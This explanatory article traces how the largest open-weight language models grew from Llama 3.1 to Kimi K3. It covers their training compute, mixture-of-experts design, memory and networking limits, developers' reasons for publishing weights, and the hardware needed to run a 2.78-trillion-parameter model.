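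The highest active parameter count is still the 405 billion of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The three largest models of 2026 have between 66 billion and 104 billion active parameters. No dense model in the set tested by Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, exceeds Llama 3.1's count either. The two largest of the nineteen dense open models in that set are further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, and the next has 124 billion parameters. Nikolić chose from models that one online service offered, so an obscure larger one could be missing, but none is known. The highest active count rose 2.1-fold a year between T5 in 2019 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, but it hasn't risen in the almost two and a half years since.

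The amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study, found to be best for a fixed amount of computation. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 for each active parameter. Moonshot trained K2 on almost the same amount, 15.5 trillion according to *Kimi K2*, but K2 has far fewer active parameters, so the ratio is 475 tokens for each.

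Llama's training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The same method gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for K2's initial training, roughly a twelfth as many, although K2 has more than two and a half times as many parameters.

### Series that include closed models

The best-known public data on model sizes come from Epoch AI, which has recorded more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to the 1950s. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the parameters, training data and training computation of the models that Epoch AI considers notable. A model qualifies if it improved on the best previous results, was heavily cited, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to train.

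A trend through these models does not track the size record, because many notable models are small and pull the line down even if the record is rising as fast as ever. The chart gives individual values but no overall growth rate, so there is no published rate to compare directly with the 2.5-fold figure.

The values also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The label describes the least certain of the three quantities, so a model may be labelled "speculative" because its training computation is a guess, even if anyone can count its parameters.

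Errors of that size would make a growth rate over a short period unreliable. If DeepSeek-V3's true size were three times smaller or larger than recorded, the annual rate over the 1.58 years to K3 would change by a factor of 3^(1 ÷ 1.58), or 2.0. The estimated 2.5-fold annual growth could then be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 4.9-fold. Over four years, even a tenfold error would change the annual rate by a factor of only 1.8. Such errors are the main difficulty with closed models, but they hardly arise with open-weight models, since anyone can check the parameter count in the published files.

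### How large are the closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders rely on rumours, passing remarks and indirect tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) collects several of these figures. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, supposedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make K3 the first open-weight model larger than it. The figures for newer models are less reliable. The chief executive of Cursor, which makes coding software, said that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's new 1.5-trillion-parameter model, but scaling01 had to guess which versions the remark referred to.

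Nikolić's method estimates a model's size without inside information. Almost every language model was trained many times on the most popular texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and larger models memorize more of them. Nikolić took 37 such texts, cut them off at random places, gave each model between 4 and 24 tokens of the passage and had it predict the next word. He combined the accuracy scores into a single index and matched it to the known sizes of the nineteen dense open models. When he left out each of the nineteen in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the known size.

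MoE models are harder to measure because each prediction uses only part of the model, so Nikolić claims only a lower bound on their size. This is either half the size estimated from the index or the size of the largest dense open model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is larger. He treats closed models the same way because nobody outside the companies knows which of them are MoE models.

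| Closed model | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed figure repeated by scaling01 |
| Grok 4.5 | about 1.5 trillion | Estimate in The Next Web, with no method given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 | about 1.5 trillion | scaling01's reading of the Cursor remark |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | about 3 trillion | Estimate in scaling01, with no method given |
| Claude Mythos | 10 trillion | Rumour reported by scaling01 |
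| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 433 billion | Nikolić's text-memory test |
| GPT-5.4 | at least 111 billion | Nikolić's text-memory test |

Nikolić's lower bounds are the most careful figures here, but they may be far below the true sizes. He tested the method on sixteen open MoE models. None of the bounds was too high, but they ranged from 86% of the true size down to 11%, for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. If the same range applies to Claude Opus 4.6, its bound of 433 billion parameters implies a true size between about 500 billion and 3.9 trillion. For GPT-5.4, the true size would be between about 130 billion and 1 trillion. The figure of 1.5 trillion from the Cursor remark is above that range, which suggests that scaling01 matched the remark to the wrong model, that Cursor's chief executive was being imprecise, or that the method underestimates GPT-5.4 by a larger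 factor than it did Xiaomi's model.

The test also measures growth poorly. GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much newer GPT-5.4 both get a lower bound of 111 billion. Nikolić takes this kind of result as a sign that some developers keep their models below a strict size limit, but OpenAI could equally have added many experts that the test barely detects. Several other closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, have bounds of exactly 405 billion, probably because there is no larger dense open model to compare them with. Dense open models have not grown since Llama 3.1, which makes closed models harder to measure.

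Growth rates for closed models are also vague. The largest size would have grown about 1.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 if GPT-5.6 has 3 trillion parameters, or about 1.7-fold a year from GPT-4 to Mythos if Mythos has 10 trillion. Both rates are slower than that of the general-purpose open record, which would mean that open models have been catching up in size. But GPT-4's figure is itself a rumour, and nobody outside the companies can rule out a larger unreleased model. Even well-informed outsiders can be badly wrong, as when *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put K3's active parameter count at 50 billion, less than half the true number.

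These figures support a rough estimate that the largest closed models are probably about as large as K3 or several times larger, but they aren't enough to establish a growth rate.

### What July 2027 might look like

The projected size of the largest open model a year after K3 depends on the growth rate and on whether new releases make up for the quiet months since July. The middle column shows the size if they do. The right-hand column shows the size if growth instead restarts from 2.78 trillion parameters on 5 December 2026.

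| Annual growth | Largest model on 27 July 2027, counting from K3's release | Counting from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Twofold | 5.6 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 7.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion |

The past jumps suggest a result between the first two rows. Since 2019, a new general-purpose record has been set about every seven months on average, and a little under eight months remain until the end of July 2027. One more jump of the usual 1.5-fold would bring the record to about 4.3 trillion parameters. This is the best single guess, but an uncertain one, because the gaps between records have ranged from 19 days to 15 months.

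No change in the record would be unusual but far from unprecedented. Seven earlier models held the record for at least as long as K3 has so far, and three of them kept it for about a year or more, though all three came out before 2023. Several recent decisions also suggest a pause. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November at the same size as K3, and MiniMax released M4 in December with 2.74 trillion parameters, just short of the record. MiniMax also reports using 20% as much computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores for its results, as for M4's initial training. Developers who find that this improves models more than adding parameters have less reason to build larger ones. Some may also lack the computing power. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) says M4 launched while investors were worried about a shortage of computing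 power for Chinese models.

For the record to double after K3's release, it would need either one unusually large jump or two ordinary ones. The clearest early sign would be an open-weight model of at least 4 trillion parameters by about February, since that would leave time for another. A developer that began training a larger model from scratch early in 2027 could still finish by July. According to Franzen, Mistral took roughly two months to train the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors, though a larger model would need more processors or more months.

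The record would grow 2.5-fold only if someone published a model of about 7 trillion parameters. Models of that size are already technically possible if the rumours about Mythos are right and if several American companies are building 10-trillion-parameter models, as scaling01 reports. This is only weak evidence about open models, because none of those companies has promised to publish the weights. A dated commitment from any developer to release a model above 5 trillion parameters would be much better evidence, though the release could still be delayed, as could that of MiniMax's model, which Constantin reported as possible in the third quarter.

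The result in July 2027 may not settle which of the two faster rates was right. The projections of 5.6 and 7.0 trillion parameters differ by a factor of 1.25, which is less than a typical jump from one record to the next. A single company's plans, or whether it publishes its weights in July or August, could determine which projection is closer.

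## Why did the record rise when it did?

The record rose quickly after 2024 mainly because mixture-of-experts (MoE) models let developers add parameters without adding much to the cost of training. Growth came in jumps because developers ran into new technical problems with larger models and often spent months improving one model before training a bigger one. The record also depends on what companies choose to release. If Meta had released Llama 4 Behemoth when it announced the model in April 2025, Behemoth would have been the largest open model until Kimi K3.

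### Size and training cost

A simple approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works back through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

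Only active parameters appear in the formula. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so all of its parameters count, and training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2 uses only 32.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so the same calculation gives 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴. K2 therefore took about a twelfth of the computation, even though it is the larger model.

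| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A dense model of K2's size | 1.04 trillion | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |

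DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, for about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. At the same speed and price, K2 would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, while the dense model in the last row would take 82 million and cost roughly $160 million. These costs cover only chip time for the training run, not staff or earlier experiments.

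The approximation leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Neither is likely to close a twelvefold gap.

Extra experts improve a model, but by less than the parameter count suggests. In small-scale experiments for *Kimi K2*, Moonshot varied the total number of experts while keeping the active parameters fixed, and compared how much computation each model needed to reach the same prediction error. Models with 8, 16 and 32 times as many experts as they used per token needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much computation as a model with 48 times as many. Doubling the number of experts therefore saved a little under a fifth of the computation, but nearly doubled the memory needed to store the model.

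DeepSeek-V3 has 32 times as many experts as it uses for each token, and K2 has 48 times as many. By Moonshot's measure, K2's extra experts saved about 13% of the training computation, but they raised the total parameter count by more than half. This tradeoff suits a developer that has plenty of memory and little computing time.

### New problems at each size

An MoE model works well only if its router spreads tokens fairly evenly. Early in training, an expert that happens to do slightly better gets more tokens, learns more from them and then gets even more, while the neglected experts learn little. Because the experts are on different chips, most chips also have to wait for the busiest one to finish.

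Developers used to discourage uneven use of experts with a penalty. For each expert, the training software multiplies the expert's share of tokens by its average router score, then adds the results. With two experts and one choice per token, an even split of tokens and scores gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a 90–10 split gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Training lowers this penalty along with the prediction error. These aims can conflict because the penalty may push a token away from the expert that would handle it best. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives this possible loss of quality as the reason for DeepSeek's alternative.

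DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per MoE layer and balances them mostly without the penalty. When choosing experts, the router adds an adjustable bonus to each one's score. The software lowers the bonus slightly if the expert is overloaded and raises it if the expert is underused. DeepSeek kept a small penalty only to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes how to train with 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

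Moonshot based K2 on DeepSeek's design but used a different optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust each parameter after a batch of text. This optimizer, Muon, improves the model more per token than the more common AdamW. In larger models, however, Muon often made the attention scores grow uncontrollably. An attention score determines how strongly one token draws on another, and the model calculates it by multiplying a "query" from one token with a "key" from the other. In a test run with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable and sometimes ruin it.

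Moonshot solved this with MuonClip, which adds a check to Muon after every adjustment. If the largest score in any attention head (one of the parallel units that compare tokens) is above 100, the software scales down the parameters that produce that head's queries and keys. For example, if the largest score is 400, the software halves both sets of parameters, which reduces the score to 100 (½ × ½ × 400). The software changes only the few heads that need it.

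K2's largest scores stayed at the limit of 100 for about the first 30% of training, then fell on their own. Moonshot trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the prediction error. This reliability matters more as models grow, because a failed run could waste millions of chip-hours.

### From K2 to K3

K3 has more layers than K2 and more experts in each layer, but each expert is smaller. The table combines figures from Moonshot AI with calculations from the two models' published dimensions.

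| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | K3 relative to K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 93 | 1.5 times |
| Experts per MoE layer | 384 | 896 | 2.3 times |
| Parameters per expert (calculated) | 44 million | 33 million | 0.75 times |
| **Total parameters** | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion | 2.7 times |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 16 | 2 times |
| Active parameters in those experts (calculated) | 21 billion | 49 billion | 2.3 times |
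| Other active parameters (calculated) | 11 billion | 56 billion | 4.8 times |
| **Total active parameters** | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion | 3.2 times |

The first three rows account for almost all of the growth in size. Multiplying them gives 1.5 × 2.3 × 0.75, or about 2.6 (2.7 with unrounded figures). The active parameter count grew even faster, mostly because of the parts that process every token, such as attention and the shared experts, so K3 differs from K2 in more than its number of experts. By the formula, each trillion tokens of training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations for K3 and 2.0 × 10²³ for K2.

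The experts that K3's router picks for a token are usually on different chips, so the token's row of numbers has to travel to each of them. In K2, that row has 7,168 numbers. K3 compresses it to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expands their combined result. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains that this halves the data sent to each expert. K3 can therefore use 16 experts per token, compared with K2's 8, without sending more data per layer (8 × 7,168 = 16 × 3,584 = 57,344).

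Balancing 896 experts was harder than balancing 256. DeepSeek's method changes each expert's bonus by a fixed amount, which someone has to choose. If the amount is too small, the load takes a long time to even out, and if it is too large, the load swings back and forth. K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates each bonus directly. Each expert should receive 16 out of every 896 tokens, or one in 56. The software measures how close each token came to being sent to a given expert, then sets that expert's bonus so that it receives one token in 56. Changing one bonus affects the other experts, so the software repeats the calculation at every training step. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the load evens out within a few steps.

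Even then, some chips can get more work than others in a given batch. Moonshot AI's training software copies busy experts onto other chips so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. Moonshot proved that this is always possible if each chip has room for as many extra experts as it normally holds. For example, in a group of 64 chips, each chip would hold 14 experts and need room for at most 14 more.

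Moonshot also replaced the usual activation function in K3's experts with one whose output cannot exceed 100, to keep numbers from growing out of control. The model's depth caused another problem, because each layer normally adds its result to a running total, and by layer 93 the early results can be hard to recover. K3 groups its layers into blocks of up to twelve and lets later layers read the combined results of earlier blocks directly. Moonshot reports that this made training about 25% more efficient with less than 2% overhead.

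The 4-bit weights did not make the initial training cheaper. Moonshot AI says that 4-bit training began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage after initial training in which a model learns from example answers, although *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes 4-bit training as part of the entire process.

Moonshot used 4-bit numbers only for the experts that the router chooses between. The other parameters, about 2% of the total, are stored at higher precision, so the download is slightly larger than it would be if every parameter used 4 bits.

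### What the 2.5-fold efficiency gain measures

Moonshot claims that K3 has 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that K3's methods need about 40% as much computation to reach the same prediction error. According to Neurohive, the company measured this error on text it had kept out of training.

The figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, data and training settings, so it doesn't measure the benefit of size. Reading more directly from blocks of layers accounts for a factor of about 1.25. K3 has 56 times as many experts as it uses, up from 48 times in K2. Moonshot's earlier experiments suggest this increase would save only about another 5%. If these gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of about 1.9.

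K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain comes on top of its extra computation. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 used 3.2 times as much computation as K2, and K2's methods would have needed about eight times as much as K2 used to reach K3's prediction error. A lower prediction error usually makes a model more capable, but the efficiency gain does not make K3 2.5 times better at any particular task.

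### The pause near one trillion parameters

After K2, Moonshot spent about a year improving the model instead of enlarging it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that estimates model sizes from factual knowledge, lists K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code at one trillion parameters each.

Moonshot was still putting a lot of computing power into training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes further training of K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. By the formula, this took around 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as many as K2's original training. Moonshot therefore roughly doubled the computation used to train the model but kept its size at a trillion parameters, so the size record doesn't reflect the extra training.

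Open-model developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before they answer. Both can improve a model without making it larger. Building on an existing model is less risky than training a new one from scratch, because the developer keeps what the model has already learned.

According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that if developers keep applying better reinforcement learning to models of about the same size, open models will end up performing much like one another while the strongest closed models pull further ahead. Moonshot concluded that open developers had to increase initial training and reinforcement learning together. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek had instead kept the number of active parameters low and focused on reducing the computation needed to process long texts.

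Moonshot had an interest in making this argument, since it was releasing the largest open model. The argument is also hard to test, because K3 differs from K2 in much more than size. But other companies had evidently reached a similar conclusion. MiniMax was already building a model of similar size when Moonshot announced K3, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days later. Training such models takes months, so neither company can have been reacting to K3.

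The companies had also learned from each other's publications. K2 uses DeepSeek-V3's basic architecture, and K3 uses DeepSeek's methods for compressing attention data and for combining several specialised models into one. Each new record-holding model came with a report explaining how to build it, which lowered the cost of the next. With K3, Moonshot AI also published six of its engineering tools under permissive licences, according to Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the release.

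### What limits further growth

The computation needed for training would not by itself stop the record from rising. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the largest open model would have 7 trillion parameters by July 2027. If the same share of parameters were active as in K3, it would have about 262 billion active parameters. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about two-thirds of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

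Memory is a more immediate constraint on total parameters. While training K2, Moonshot used two bytes to store each parameter and another four for a running record of how it should change. This came to about 6 TB, spread over 256 chips. With other data included, each chip held about 30 GB, and the rest of its memory was needed for the intermediate results of the calculation. These results still did not all fit, so Moonshot recalculated some when it needed them again and moved others to the computers' ordinary memory.

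The same method would need 16.7 TB for K3, or about 65 GB on each of 256 chips. An H800 has 80 GB, so only about 15 GB per chip would be left for everything else. At 10 trillion parameters, the total would be 60 TB, which would fill 750 H800s and leave no memory for processing tokens. A developer can buy chips with more memory or spread the model over more chips, but spreading it increases the traffic between chips.

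This limit already affected K2's design. DeepSeek had trained V3 with a scheduling method that overlaps communication with computation but doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients. Moonshot rejected it because the added overhead was too high for a model with over a trillion parameters.

The links between chips are another limit. Each computer used to train K2 had eight H800s joined by fast connections, with slower connections between computers. An MoE model constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips, and if the links can't keep up, the chips sit idle. Moonshot spread each set of K2's experts over only 16 chips, the smallest workable number, so that the chips could send data while doing other calculations.

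K3's compressed rows eased this constraint. Data sent to experts per token grew only with the number of layers, by a factor of about 1.5, while the arithmetic per token grew 3.2-fold. Each chip therefore does about twice as much calculation for every number it sends. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) with fast links between them, which few organisations have.

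Most of the companies that publish large models also have much less computing power than their closed competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. MiniMax and Zhipu also used more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so a developer needs much more money than one successful run costs. Epoch AI expects the gap not to narrow much in the next two or three years because of US export controls and China's difficulties in making its own advanced chips.

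Chinese developers have partly made up for this by putting a larger share of their chips into training. They have had fewer users to serve than the American companies, according to the newsletter Interconnects. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, because chips that are serving customers can't be used to train a larger model. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers.

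Mistral's experience suggests that a medium-sized company can train a model with a trillion parameters, at least. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. That is roughly twice what DeepSeek used for V3, though Mistral's chips were newer. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the previous version, with 675 billion parameters, on 3,000 chips.

Training data competes with active parameters for the same computation. If a developer uses a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, the compute formula becomes:

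training compute = 6 × tokens per active parameter × active parameters²

Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per active parameter rose 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute would have had to cut the active parameter count by a factor of √3.1, or about 1.8, each year. To keep the count steady, developers needed 3.1 times as much compute each year.

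K2 shows how large this effect can be. K2's training computation could have trained a model with about 114 billion active parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens, if Moonshot had used the much lower ratio of tokens to active parameters that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot chose fewer active parameters and more data, which also makes the model cheaper to run. Keeping K2's ratio for K3 would have taken about 50 trillion tokens and ten times K2's computation.

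Good text is also in short supply. For K2, Moonshot had a language model reword some of its best material so that it could train on the same facts more than once. In one experiment, a model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a test of factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten reworded versions scored 28.9%. Rewording may introduce errors, so Moonshot considers it an open question how far such synthetic text can support larger models.

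A developer who is short of data can still increase total parameters by adding experts while keeping the active count the same. But Moonshot's experiments suggest that this takes a lot of memory and brings only modest gains. The record is therefore most likely to keep rising if developers can also increase active parameters, as Moonshot did with K3.

### Whether to publish

Companies that publish their weights give up some control and help their competitors, so they need a reason to do it. Interconnects argues that most Chinese developers started because they wanted users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, which would have been harder to get with a closed model. A developer that no longer needs open weights to get these has less reason to publish.

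Meta's shift away from open models had the largest effect on the record. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. Nine months later, Meta announced Behemoth, which was about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3, then the record-holder. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta then discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. If Meta had released Behemoth in the spring of 2025, neither Kimi K2 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have held the record, and an American company would have kept it until July 2026. The 2025 record therefore understates how large a model developers could build.

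Alibaba, by contrast, moved toward openness. It used to publish its smaller Qwen models and sell access to the largest ones, called Max, through its cloud business. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed. But in July, a few days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Competition from K3 may have influenced the decision to publish, but it came too late to affect the model's size. The Chinese company Baidu had made a similar change a year earlier and gave DeepSeek's success with open models as a reason.

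Moonshot kept publishing its models but tightened its terms. K2's licence required large businesses only to display the model's name, while K3's lets Moonshot refuse permission to those that sell access to models. The revenue threshold also fell to a twelfth of its earlier level. Willison's comparison of the two licences shows that K2's $20 million applied to a single month, while K3's applies to a year.

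The new terms protect Moonshot from large companies that could sell K3 without having paid to train it. They might also make it easier for Moonshot to justify publishing its next model, which will probably cost more to train. Even with these terms, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, when Willison wrote about the release.

Mistral published Large 4 in stages, partly so that developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities could test the model before its weights came out. MiniMax is also waiting for safety evaluations before publishing M4. A delay of a few weeks hardly affects the long-term growth of the record, but a bad evaluation result could keep a model off the list altogether.

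The Chinese government has so far encouraged developers to publish their models. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI and to spreading it around the world. This was the first known public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader, according to Interconnects. Interconnects expects the government to step in if officials come to see the models as dangerous, so Xi's support does not guarantee that developers will keep publishing ever larger ones.

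American policy could also weaken the incentive to publish. According to Axios reporting quoted by Interconnects, US officials have considered several restrictions on Chinese models. One would have let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Chinese developers publish partly to reach American users, and such a rule would make that harder.

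In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. K3's weights were public by then, so the exemption should cover them, but an unreleased model may need a simplified licence before its developer can publish it. If the final rules cover such models, they could add a step between training a record-breaking model and releasing it.

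## Who can run a model of this size?

Running Kimi K3 takes at least eight of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more. Very few people own that much hardware, so nearly all K3 users access it through a company that hosts it. Kimi K2, which has a little over a third as many parameters, can run on two expensive desktop computers.

### The memory K3 needs

An accelerator works fast only on data in its own memory. A B300 has 288 GB, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs language models. K3's weights take up 1,561 GB, so six B300s could hold them.

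The server also has to store information about the text it is processing. In 24 of K3's 93 layers, each new token draws directly on every earlier one, so the server keeps 576 numbers per layer for each token, based on the dimensions on InferenceX's page about Moonshot AI's model. At two bytes per number, these take 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, or about 29 GB for K3's longest input, a little over a million tokens. The other 69 layers keep a running summary that takes roughly 0.4 GB per conversation, however long the text is. The software often keeps several copies of this summary so that it can return to an earlier point.

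Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, which leaves 743 GB after the weights, or 93 GB per chip. In the arrangement that answers a single user fastest, the software splits the weights between the chips but gives every chip a full copy of each conversation's cache, so there is room for at most three conversations of a million tokens each. Without the duplicate copies, the same memory should hold 25.

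Weights can also take more space in memory than on disk. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, describes running K3 on 32 older H100s. Each chip held about 64 GB of weights, according to the log, rather than the 49 GB that an even split would give, probably because the software copies some parts of the model to every chip. This left the server with room for 140,352 tokens of text in total, too few for a million-token input. Hyperstack says that the full million-token context was available, but this was only the limit in the server's settings.

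vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) accordingly describes K3 as barely fitting in one machine with eight B300s. The last column of the table comes from the SGLang guide to Moonshot AI's K3, written by the developers of another open-source serving program.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips that could hold the weights | Chips in SGLang's smallest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
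| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The set-ups need extra chips partly for the caches and partly because the software has to split each layer evenly across the chips. K3 has 96 attention heads and rows of 7,168 numbers, and the number of chips has to divide both, so it can only be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Twenty H100s could hold the weights, but the software couldn't divide the layers evenly among them.

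### Why 64 accelerators can be cheaper than eight

To generate a token, the chips have to read every parameter the token uses. For one K3 user, this comes to about 138 GB, of which 112 GB is for the parts that process every token and 26 GB is for the experts the router picks. A server that generates tokens for many users at once can read each part once and use it for all of them.

| Users served at once | Share of experts read | Total data read | Data read per token |
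|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 138 GB | 138 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 1,000 | all | 1,560 GB | 1.6 GB |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that the router spreads tokens evenly, and they leave out the caches. They show why a host wants as many simultaneous users as possible. But each user needs memory, and SGLang's eight-B300 set-up can handle only 60 to 101 requests at once, depending on the settings.

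Adding chips eases this limit more than proportionally, because the chips can share one copy of the experts. Sixty-four B300s have 18.4 TB of memory, and storing one copy of the weights leaves 16.9 TB free, about 23 times as much as on eight chips. The actual gain is smaller because large set-ups often copy the attention parts to every chip.

In vLLM's tests, eight chips from the same generation produced 111 tokens per second for a single user, or 14 per chip. Adding a small model that drafts several tokens for K3 to check together raised the total to 331. SGLang's developers reached about 3,000 tokens per second per chip in a test with 64 chips. That figure may include input tokens, which are faster to process, but most of the difference comes from serving many users at once. At that speed, even a chip that cost $10 an hour to rent would process a million tokens for less than a dollar.

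Fast links between the chips also matter. Moonshot AI says it recommends 64 or more chips because K3 runs more efficiently on larger groups of closely connected chips. NVIDIA sells cabinets of 72 chips for this purpose, with links that carry 130 TB per second in total, according to its post about Qwen3.8-Max.

A cheaper arrangement can perform very badly. In Hyperstack's test, four machines connected by ordinary Ethernet generated 5.8 tokens per second for one user, or 14 for four users together. The 32 H100 chips cost $64 an hour, so even with four users a million tokens would cost about $1,270, while Moonshot charges $15. The network was only part of the problem, since H100s also lack hardware for 4-bit arithmetic and Hyperstack did not use a draft model.

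A commercial service can use fewer than 64 chips. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a small hosting company's set-up with 16 B300s, in which one machine processes users' inputs and the other generates the answers. vLLM's recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 recommends several machines for production traffic but doesn't set a minimum of 64 chips.

### Running large models on desktops and laptops

In November 2025, Moonshot published K2 Thinking, which is the same size as K2 but stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, so the download is 594 GB instead of 1.03 TB. Willison (2026) reports that Awni Hannun, who develops software for running models on Apple computers, ran it at 15 tokens per second on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, and puts the price at about $10,000 per machine. A user of a later version averaged 20 tokens per second on two Mac Studios, according to the guide *MLX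 g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average*.

That is fast enough for one person to read along. Mac Studios suit these models because the processor and graphics chip share one large memory. In a data centre, four B300s are enough to run a trillion-parameter model, according to vLLM's recipe for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

K3 is slightly too large for three such desktops, which would have 1,536 GB of memory in total. MindStudio, a software company, describes a test in which K3 ran on four Mac Studios and generated about 14.7 tokens per second. The machines cost around $16,000 each, or $64,000 in total. They read input at 238 tokens per second, so someone who gave K3 a 100,000-token document would wait about seven minutes for the answer to begin. In the same test, K3 took about four hours to build a web app that a cloud service, using other models, built in 15 minutes.

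Storing the weights with fewer bits would let K3 run on less hardware, but it can make the answers worse. Hannun reported no loss of quality with K2 Thinking, which is plausible because Moonshot had trained that model to work with 4-bit numbers. K3's published weights are also mostly 4-bit, so compressing them further saves less space. WASTE, a program described in a post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, compresses K3's experts to 3 bits and shrinks the whole model to 1.05 TB. Its developers measured an error of 19.4% in the experts' parameters, compared with about 15.2% at 4 bits. Someone would have to give both versions the same tests to find out how much this harms the answers.

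WASTE also moves the experts to slower storage. It keeps in memory the parts that process every token, and reads the chosen experts from the computer's solid-state drive as needed. With this method, K3 runs on a laptop with 64 GB of memory at about one token every three seconds. Each token needs around 17 GB of expert data, and reading it takes more than half of that time. When the experts are read from an external USB drive, each token takes 13 seconds.

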